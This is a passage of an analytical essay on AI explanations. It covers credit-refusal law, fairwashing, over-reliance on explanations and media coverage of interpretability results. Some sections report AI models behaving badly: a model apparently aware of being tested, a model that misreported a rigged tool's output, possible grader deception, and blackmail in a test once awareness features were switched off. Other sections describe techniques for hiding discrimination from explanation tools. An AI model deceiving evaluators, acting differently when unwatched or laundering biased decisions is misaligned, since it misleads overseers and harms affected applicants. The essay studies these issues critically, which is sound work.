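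The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and why it gave the result it did in her case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough.

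A pipeline could fail this standard in two ways. A printout of several hundred labelled features would probably be too much like a description of every step. A fluent paragraph would be easy to understand but would still fail if it wasn't faithful to what the model did.

The judgment is less helpful to people who want to check what they are told. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, the value it had given the woman on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's proposal. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right, as Austria's did.

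A lender might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, makes that harder. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* reproduces its wording. People can ask the organisation using a high-risk system what part the system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The article covers most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, including credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that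 the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

It is unclear when this right starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties of companies that supply or use the listed systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. But a legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says whatever the Omnibus did not postpone still applies from August 2026. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, not in its chapter on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it was not postponed and the right already exists. A cautious lender would assume it does, but an applicant probably shouldn't count on it before December 2027.

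### American law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to reasons. According to Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to send a decision, and a refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a lender whose model has hundreds of active features has to find out which few mattered.

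The reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. "Your score was too low" is not enough. If the age of a car was the real reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. American law requires less explanation of the logic than European law does, but it is stricter about naming the exact factor.

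The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained what this means for complex models in two circulars. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB cautioned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. The second circular, described in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023), said that lenders can't just pick the closest reason from a sample checklist.

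The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The withdrawal had a limited effect on the rules, because the circulars mostly restated Regulation B and its official interpretations, which still require accurate reasons. It may have a larger effect on enforcement, since the CFPB said in the same notice that it is reducing its enforcement to what statute requires.

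A separate rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, makes it harder to challenge reasons that are accurate but unfair. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, explains the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Under the new rule, a neutral-looking criterion counts as a proxy for a protected trait only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people. The rule did not change the section on refusal notices.

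Other laws fill part of the gap. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims about unequal effects in mortgage lending, as NCLC points out. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own standard for unequal effects in credit decisions, and that a lawsuit against the federal rule is moving slowly.

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026) describes the rules that the state proposed in August. Companies would have to give people the principal reasons for a decision against them and let them see and correct the data behind it. Some people could also have the decision reviewed by a trained, independent person, who couldn't use the system under review to help judge the decision. It's unclear whether this restriction would exclude text from an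 NLA, which is built from copies of the model it explains. The state has since adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

### Testing the reason for a refusal

Many lenders use scorecards that add up points for a few known facts, so they can tell from the points why they refused an applicant. An interpretation pipeline becomes relevant when a lender uses a neural network instead.

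Suppose a bank has a language model read applications and bank statements and estimate each applicant's risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 8%. One applicant gets 11%, and the pipeline reports that a feature labelled "unstable income" was strongly active on her statements. The statements show freelance earnings that vary from month to month, and four months of maternity pay.

The bank should first change her income history and run the model again to find out whether that history made a difference. The figures here are invented.

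| Version of the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As she submitted it | 11% | Refuse |
| Same yearly income in twelve equal payments, four still marked as maternity pay | 10% | Refuse |
| Original amounts and dates, with the maternity pay marked as wages | 7% | Approve |

The label described her statements fairly, and steadier payments would have helped a little. But the words "maternity pay" made the difference between refusal and approval, so a letter giving "unstable income" as the main reason would have been wrong.

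Switching the feature off inside the model would help show what went wrong. If the risk then fell below 8%, the feature probably responds to maternity pay as well, and its label makes it sound fairer than it is. If the risk hardly changed, the feature was active but had little effect on the decision.

If the bank edits the statements for a rerun but leaves the payslips unchanged, the contradiction between them may affect the model's decision. Language models can also change their answers when the wording changes, so the bank should try several wordings of each edit. Sometimes a decision reverses only when two things change together, which the bank would miss if it tested one change at a time.

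### Testing for a hidden protected trait

One suspicious result doesn't show how the model treats women in general, so the bank should make the same edit to many applications and compare women and men whose incomes vary equally. If the feature is active for 30% of these women and 15% of these men, it responds to something besides variation in income. The bank would then have to check whether the difference leads to more refusals among women who would have repaid.

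No explanation of a single application can settle this, because the answer depends on other people's applications. Outside mortgages, American lenders also generally may not ask applicants about their sex or race, so they have to estimate those traits or rely on edited applications. An NLA might help if its output mentions that the model has inferred the applicant's gender, but an output that doesn't mention gender proves very little.

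Regulation B also bars lenders from assuming that some groups will have interrupted incomes because they will have children. A refusal based on maternity pay therefore looks unlawful. Under the new rule, the bank might answer that nobody intended the model to treat women differently. That answer would be harder to believe if the bank had seen the test results and kept using the model, so a cynical bank has a reason not to run the test.

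### Putting the reason in terms the applicant can contest

Small differences in wording can make a reason false. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent resident. His current income was sufficient, but the bank doubted that it would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because that would be inaccurate, and suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

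An automatic label could easily fail to distinguish between income that is too low, income that varies and income that may stop. The applicant would need a recent payslip to answer the first concern, a longer record of earnings for the second, and perhaps an employment contract for the third.

Suppose the tests on another application do point to variable income. The bank could write that it found no income in March or April, that the applicant's income in the other months ranged from €900 to €4,200, and that it would have approved the loan if the same yearly income had arrived in equal payments. These details, which "unstable income" alone would leave out, might let the applicant correct the bank by replying that the payments for March and April went into a different account.

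The sentence about equal payments is a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter and co-authors proposed in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without revealing how the model works internally. It is also close to what the Court of Justice suggested might be enough. But any one of several changes would often reverse the decision, and the lender chooses which to mention. It could choose one that the applicant can't make, or one that draws attention away from a more troubling factor. The advice can also go out of date if the lender replaces its model before the applicant applies again.

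The pipeline's text is useful mainly for suggesting what to test, and perhaps for helping to draft the letter. The bank needs to rerun the model to find out what changes the decision, and the applicant may be the only one who knows that a record is wrong. If a loan officer or a separate rule also played a part, even a perfect explanation of the model would leave that out.

### Uses in finance and medicine

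*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI systems with interpretability tools. In a 2025 paper, "Beyond the Black Box", Tatsat and Shater used features inside language models to study financial tasks such as trading and judging the sentiment of news, and to look for bias and invented facts. This kind of work could help a bank notice that a model relies on something it shouldn't, but a customer who wants to know why they were refused would still need the tests described above.

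*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Fazl Barez, January 2026) is a detailed proposal for explaining individual decisions. Its example is a system that a family doctor could question about a suggested diagnosis. The proposal is a research agenda meant mainly for AI safety, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

In one example, a model suggests that a patient has iron deficiency. The doctor asks why, and the system answers that the model linked the patient's fatigue to a condition common in that age group. The doctor knows the patient belongs to a smaller group in which this assumption doesn't hold, and says so. An AI agent then finds the responsible parts of the model, compares ways of changing them, makes a permanent correction and reports any side effects.

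Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert see that something is wrong. An explanation that leads a doctor to trust a wrong answer fails, even if the doctor likes it. For decisions about individuals, this is a better standard than a label score. Researchers could test it by giving doctors cases with known errors and counting how many they catch with and without the explanation. They would also have to count the correct diagnoses that the explanation led doctors to reject.

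A second example in the paper shows why permanent corrections are risky. A patient has a cough, is short of breath and has just taken a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system reports that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez presents jet lag as the more probable diagnosis that the model overlooked. But jet lag doesn't make people short of breath, and many doctors would want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, which is more likely after a long flight. The explanation would be useful if seeing that the model hadn't accounted for the flight made a doctor think of a clot. If the doctor corrected the model towards jet lag, the mistake could affect future patients. The agenda includes checks for side effects, but a check designed around the wrong diagnosis might not catch the mistake.

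The doctor also receives the explanation in this design, although the patient bears the consequences of the diagnosis. A patient who wants to contest it would still need the doctor to pass on the explanation.

### Fairwashing

An organisation can also give an acceptable-looking explanation for an unfair decision. Researchers call this fairwashing, a term from a 2019 paper in which Ulrich Aïvodji and co-authors showed how to do it systematically.

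"Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization" describes a program called LaundryML, which searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with a model but treat groups of people more equally. The researchers tested it on models trained on two well-known datasets, one about people's incomes and the other about reoffending. The models' predictions favoured some groups over others, and LaundryML found lists that met its criteria for both datasets. A company could show an auditor one of these lists as a summary of how its model works. For individual decisions, the researchers looked for a fair-looking list that gave the person the same result as the real model.

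A simple calculation shows how much a summary like this can hide. Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Now take a rule list that agrees with the model on 90% of these 2,000 people. If the 200 disagreements consist of 100 extra approvals for women and 100 extra refusals for men, the rule list approves 500 of each. It has no gap at all. With two groups of equal size,

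largest gap that can disappear = 2 × (1 − agreement)

Even 95% agreement could therefore hide a gap of 10 points.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and co-authors showed how a classifier can hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools. These tools make many small changes to a person's data and measure how the model's output changes, but many of the altered records don't look like real people's. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated on real records but applied harmless rules to records that looked artificial. The tools then often reported the harmless rules as the basis for the classifiers' decisions.

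In 2021 Aïvodji and three co-authors found that a fairwashed explanation could also work for people outside the original sample, and even for other models, which makes it harder to catch. But in 2022 Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and co-authors found that fairwashed summaries disagree with the model in different ways for different groups, which gives auditors a sign to look for. In the example above, all the errors for women are extra approvals and all the errors for men are extra refusals. An honest approximation would be less likely to show this pattern. Auditors need the model's real decisions to check for it.

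### Whether cheap explanations make fairwashing easier

These experiments used tables of data and explanations made of rules or weights, so they don't show how easily someone could misuse a pipeline that writes ordinary sentences. There is still good reason to expect misuse, because a bank could generate many explanations of one refusal, as Choi and colleagues' pipeline does for each neuron, and keep the one that sounds most acceptable.

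Suppose that 90% of the explanations a pipeline writes for a biased refusal mention maternity pay. If the bank generates 25 of them independently, the chance that at least one leaves it out is 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵). The bank could send that one to the applicant without writing anything false itself. A compliance team that kept adjusting the explainer's instructions until complaints fell could also end up sending explanations that omit maternity pay, without meaning to mislead anyone.

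Automation also makes explanations cheaper to test. Suppose a bank has given "unstable income" as the main reason for 1,000 refusals. An investigator could run ten slightly different versions of each application with the income evened out. At a cent per run, the whole test would cost $100. If only 50 of the 1,000 decisions change, the stated reason is probably wrong, or at least incomplete, for most of the others. The investigator wouldn't need to see the model's activations or trust any explainer model, and could also compare refusals between men and women with similar incomes.

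An applicant can't test a lender's stated reason with one application and no access to the model. Someone else has to, and the CFPB's retreat from enforcement makes it less likely that a federal regulator will. For now, I think easily generated explanations probably help a dishonest lender more than they help a rejected applicant. That could change if lenders had to keep the version of the model they used, the application data, and every explanation they generated, including the ones they didn't send. Colorado's proposed rules would make companies keep documentation for three years. If those records included enough to repeat the decision, an investigator could test the reason long after the rejection.

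## Presenting explanations without creating unwarranted trust

People often accept more of an AI system's advice when it includes an explanation, even if the advice is wrong. Developers who publish fluent explanations of a model may therefore create unwarranted trust by accident, and a dishonest lender can do so deliberately.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the confidence someone feels in a system. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the system's advice or acting on its explanations. A system is trustworthy if it is right often enough to deserve that reliance.

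Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and the two can differ. An auditor may say that she distrusts text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but still build her report around it because the report is due tomorrow and she has nothing better. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only when they know the right answer. A survey that asks users whether the explanations were helpful measures trust rather than over-reliance.

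Zana Buçinca and co-authors (2021) found that a design can improve people's judgement while lowering their trust. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who saw a suggestion and its explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that picks the design its users like best could therefore pick the one that leads them to accept the most wrong suggestions.

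### What experiments with people have found

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and co-authors compared AI advice with and without explanations. Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants working alone. The AI's advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

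Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) found conditions under which explanations reduce over-reliance. In five studies with 731 participants, people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check for themselves. On hard ones, an explanation that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced over-reliance. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected over-reliance. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

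Some claims in an NLA's text are easier to check than others. If the text suggests that a model answered in Russian because the user mentioned vodka, an auditor can change that word and rerun the model. Checking a suggestion that the model wanted to mislead a grader could take days. The maze results imply that people are likely to over-rely most on claims about motives, for which nobody has measured an error rate.

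More recent experiments used explanations written by language models, which are closer to what a pipeline produces. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and co-authors (2025), people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect of length is a reason for caution with NLAs, which write several paragraphs about a single activation however little there is to report.

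Valdemar Danry and co-authors (2025) studied deliberately false explanations by collecting 11,780 judgements of news headlines from 589 people. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They were also more effective than an AI's unexplained wrong verdicts at making people believe false headlines and doubt true ones. The effect was weaker when the explanations had faulty logic, because people found them less credible.

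In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and co-authors gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained contradictions.

Tidying up NLA text before showing it to others can remove information. The text often contains contradictions, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a rewrite that removed them, the reconstructor did substantially worse at rebuilding the activation. Without the contradictions, readers would also lose a useful sign that something was wrong.

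None of these experiments used feature labels or verbalized activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest. During two-hour video calls, each participant had 30 minutes to explore a news article classifier with a tool called SAEfarer. The tool listed the model's SAE features with their error rates and the texts that activated them most, and participants looked for features associated with the label "Sports" or with the model's mistakes. The researchers left the task open so that people could explore in their own way. This kind of study can show how people use features but can't measure how often they would accept a false label.

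The evidence about over-reliance therefore comes from other kinds of explanation. Most participants in those studies were ordinary people doing short online tasks. Professional auditors may be more sceptical, or may be under more pressure to find something.

### One hundred decisions with and without explanations

In an invented example, someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. When the AI's advice comes with explanations, the share of right advice she accepts rises from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong advice she accepts rises from 40% to 70%.

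| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts right advice | 68 | 76 |
| Rejects right advice | 12 | 4 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 8 | 14 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

Her accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent, so a developer could truthfully report that explanations improve decisions. But she now accepts wrong advice in 14 cases instead of 8. She accepts 90 pieces of advice in all, although only 80 of the pieces she receives are correct.

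The small gain depends on how good the AI is. For every 100 decisions,

change in correct decisions = 0.10 × (cases where the AI is right) − 0.30 × (cases where it is wrong)

If the AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, this gives a gain of 2. If it is right in 70 and wrong in 30, this gives a loss of 2. The two effects cancel out when it is right in 75. A company that tests its explanations on easy cases and then uses them on harder ones could make its staff less accurate without noticing.

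This gain also depends on counting all mistakes as equally bad. The explanations prevent 8 wrongful rejections of good advice and cause 6 wrongful acceptances of bad advice. If accepting bad advice is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the explanations do more harm than good. In a safety audit, missing a dangerous model is probably much worse than delaying a safe one.

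If an explanation left her acceptance of right advice at 85% but cut her acceptance of wrong advice to 20%, she would do better on both counts, making 84 correct decisions and accepting wrong advice only four times, though users might well call that explanation less convincing.

### Whether people want explanations

People may want an explanation even if it doesn't improve a decision. In seven studies with 2,475 participants, Anne-Marie Nussberger and co-authors (2022) found that people valued interpretability across many uses of AI, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same situations, they chose accuracy over interpretability when they couldn't have both.

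Sabine van der Veer and co-authors (2021) ran two five-day citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members, who compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. Jurors preferred accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios. In the other two scenarios, one of which was recruitment, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations would help people improve their chances next time and help others notice bias.

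A patient may therefore be content with an accurate system that can't explain itself, while a rejected job applicant may not be. Neither study gives a company much reason to offer explanations that are often false. The jurors wanted explanations that people could learn from, and a job applicant who acts on a false explanation may waste months working on the wrong thing.

Both studies also predate NLAs by several years. Researchers could usefully ask people whether they would prefer a fluent explanation with a high error rate, a short one that has passed a test, or no explanation at all.

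### How the NLA results reached the public

Developers increasingly need to explain their models' behaviour to people outside the field. Lindsey (2026), describing the work of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". He adds that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, putting the word in quotation marks. Anthropic's earlier accounts of its NLA results were not always as careful.

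In their abstract, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases where Claude "believed, but did not say," that it was in a test. In the introduction, they explain that nobody can observe the model's beliefs. Much later, they warn that a reading of 20% on their measure doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. Someone who reads only the abstract misses these warnings.

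Anthropic's public summary went further, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The launch thread said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The summary gives the headline figures for test awareness, including 26% on a coding benchmark, but leaves out the warning about calibration. It also doesn't mention that one flagged explanation out of 50 was enough to count a whole transcript as showing awareness.

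But the summary does include the most important limitation, which is that explanations can be wrong. Anthropic gives an example in which the NLA invented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and warns that such errors could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. It recommends reading explanations for themes and looking for independent evidence.

*AI safety tests have a new problem*, a report by the technology news site The Decoder, has the strongest wording and some of the most useful numbers. The full headline adds that models "are now faking their own reasoning traces", although the NLA results mostly concern what models left out of their written reasoning. Further down, the article reports that claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, compared with 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Anthropic's summary doesn't include these figures,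 but unlike the article, it warns that claims about a model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way.

The wording also grew more certain from one account to the next.

| Account | Suspicion of a test | The false "No_macro_used" variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude "believed" it was in a test (abstract), but its beliefs are unobservable (main text) | NLA explanations "suggest" that the model was reasoning about a grader |
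| Anthropic | NLAs "suggest" that Claude suspects tests more often than it lets on | NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection |
| The Decoder | "Models secretly think about the evaluator without saying so" | "a deliberate attempt to deceive the suspected grader" |

The evidence for the motive was the same in all three cases, and no second method had confirmed it. The Decoder went furthest beyond that evidence, but Anthropic had replaced "suggest" with "revealed" before any journalist was involved.

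Critics can also get the limits wrong. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, lists three problems that he thinks Anthropic's announcement left out. One is that the NLA's inner-monologue style is partly inherited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated the first training texts by asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" as it reads a passage, and they concede that this prompt "leads the witness". The NLA's output therefore sounds like thought partly because it was trained on Claude Opus 4.5's answers to that prompt.

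Dubach is less reliable on the auditing exercise. NLAs helped agents that had no access to the training data and agents that could search all of it, but not agents limited to the first-stage data. Dubach writes that they help only the first group. He also opens with the 26% figure as though it measured what Claude was thinking, and doesn't mention that it isn't calibrated until the questions and answers at the end.

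### Headlines about thoughts

Much the same happened in July 2026, when Anthropic announced another method, the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns in a model's activations that each correspond to a word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that when one of these patterns is active, the model has the word "on its mind".

The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026) attributes the claim to the company and puts the doubtful word "thoughts" in quotation marks. The Decoder's headline, *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, makes its claim without attribution or quotation marks.

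In one experiment with the lens, researchers used the test in which Claude can blackmail an engineer. When they switched off patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude Sonnet 4.5 threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by awareness of the test. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* quotes this cautious wording in full, but its headline suggests that the model always behaved badly once the patterns were off.

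Avoiding words normally used for people doesn't by itself make a description of a model accurate. The Free Press' *AI Isn’t Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is* reasonably objects to Anthropic's claim that Claude could reason "in its head", which made the machine sound alive. But the article then says that Claude "has code it can target and deploy". The researchers found patterns of activity, not code in the programming sense.

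News reports can also create too much trust in the model. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* said there was "no reason for concern" about the released version, because many of the worst behaviours came from earlier versions and Anthropic had since mitigated them. The mitigation is good news, but auditors miss planted faults too often for the evidence to support so strong a reassurance.

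Numbers in technical documents can be just as misleading. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A casual reader would take the 43% as the share of transcripts in which the model knew it was being tested.

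The definition is narrower. A score of 6 or more means that the readings of the model's internals connect its awareness to a concrete choice. A model that suspected it was being tested but didn't act on the suspicion could score between 2 and 5, so the 43% could be well below the share of transcripts with any awareness. cheema complains that the wording is confusing and the disclosure incomplete, and wants Anthropic to report how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction, since readers need this to decide how far to trust the tests.

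### Ways of helping readers find mistakes

Anyone who publishes an explanation should include an error rate next to it for each kind of claim it contains. Based on The Decoder's figures, a publisher of NLA text could report that about a third of the claims about themes are wrong, as are about three quarters of the specific quotes and numbers. The publisher should also state that the error rate for claims about motives is unknown.

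A label's accuracy also has to be measured on text similar to the text it will be used on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a test of feature labels on Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Features labeled with a certain meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were the same. Users could not have known this from the labels. A moderator searching Serbian text who saw only an English accuracy score for "threats of violence" would be too confident in a search that found nothing.

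Separating themes from details would make NLA text safer to skim. An interface could first list the themes that recur over many tokens and hide names, quotations and numbers until the reader asks for them. The reader should still be able to see the original text, including its contradictions. A summary by another language model would be shorter and easier to read, but it might make the explanation seem more coherent than it is.

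When a tool answers questions, readers need to see the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles and found that simple rewordings changed their scores by about 10%. In one version they asked why the assistant had given its answer, and in another they asked whether it had done so "out of ethical concern", which suggests an answer. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a confident but invented reason involving memorable brand names. Publishing answers to several versions of a question would expose some of these inventions.

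Dubach suggests asking developers whether they have used readable activations as a reward in training. If they have, the model may have learned to produce activations that translate into harmless-sounding text, and its explanations deserve less weight. A one-line statement would be enough to tell readers whether developers trained the model this way.

As in an audit report, each important claim needs its supporting test beside it, or a statement that there isn't one. Take the case in which a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. A careful public account could read as follows:

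The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492. The NLA's text described an answer the model had worked out before it used the tool, and a second method, an attribution graph, supports this. The text also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer, but no second method has tested whether the model meant to mislead the user.

This version is five sentences long, much longer than "Claude trusted its own sums", but a journalist could shorten it without turning a guess about the model's motive into a fact. It also attributes the uncertain parts to the NLA, so a reader can see where the evidence comes from.

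Developers should then test whether these measures work. They could plant errors in some explanations, show them to the people who will use them, and count how many errors readers catch with each version of the page. This applies Barez's standard for doctors to every other audience. Developers can easily plant factual errors by changing a name or a number. To plant errors about a model's motives, researchers can use test models with planted faults, because they know the real cause and can write a false one to show beside it.

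They also have to count the sound explanations that readers reject. Suppose each reader sees ten explanations with planted errors and ten without. With the plain version, the average reader catches four errors and wrongly rejects one sound explanation. With a version full of warnings, the average reader catches six errors but wrongly rejects three sound explanations. In both cases the reader judges 13 of the 20 correctly, so the warnings have made people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

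Such a test can be small. Researchers would need about 95 independent judgements of planted errors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so ten readers judging ten errors each would be too few, but several dozen readers might be enough. A developer that publishes the output of NLAs could easily afford the test, given how much NLAs cost to train.

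## Learning from models in science and medicine

A scientist who hopes to learn something new from a model has to turn an explanation of the model into a prediction about the world and test that prediction. She can't plant errors in the explanation to see whether readers notice them, as developers can, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

Researchers hope that a model trained on billions of measurements has found a pattern that people have missed. Accurate predictions don't show what the pattern is, but interpretation can sometimes narrow thousands of possible signals to a few worth testing. Two cases, one in chess and one in Alzheimer's disease, show how this works. No explainer model wrote the explanation in either case, so both needed more expert work than labelling features does.

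### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, Tom McGrath and co-authors found many human concepts in its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that human players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

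They represent a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out one direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and several lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector v that scores the preferred line higher:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

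Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at move t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same move of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, pushes most of them to zero. If the preferred line gave (3, 1) and the rejected line (1, 1), v would put all its weight on the first number, because the second doesn't distinguish the lines. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so a working version has to rule that out.)

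The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas the program learned late in training. They then filtered the vectors in two ways.

The first filter kept only concepts that another AI could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of these examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

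The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if the AlphaZero patterns gave a better match throughout. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could still pass as new.

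### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
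| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king's position, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That exchange would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

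Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number gains and losses in this pattern give a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be unlikely by chance (roughly one time in 50 at best), but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

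Another possibility is that the grandmasters learned only that these puzzles have strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think that players of this standard look for strange moves anyway. Unlike the experiment with the AI student, the grandmaster study had no control condition. A second group who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this explanation, but recruiting one would have been difficult because there are few world champions.

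People chose the layers and thresholds, and software then did the searching and filtering. The method doesn't describe the concepts in words, so the researchers wrote their own descriptions, which they warn may be incomplete. The grandmasters learned only from examples, which avoids the problem of false descriptions but requires great expertise. Outsiders can study the published puzzles but can't repeat the search, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

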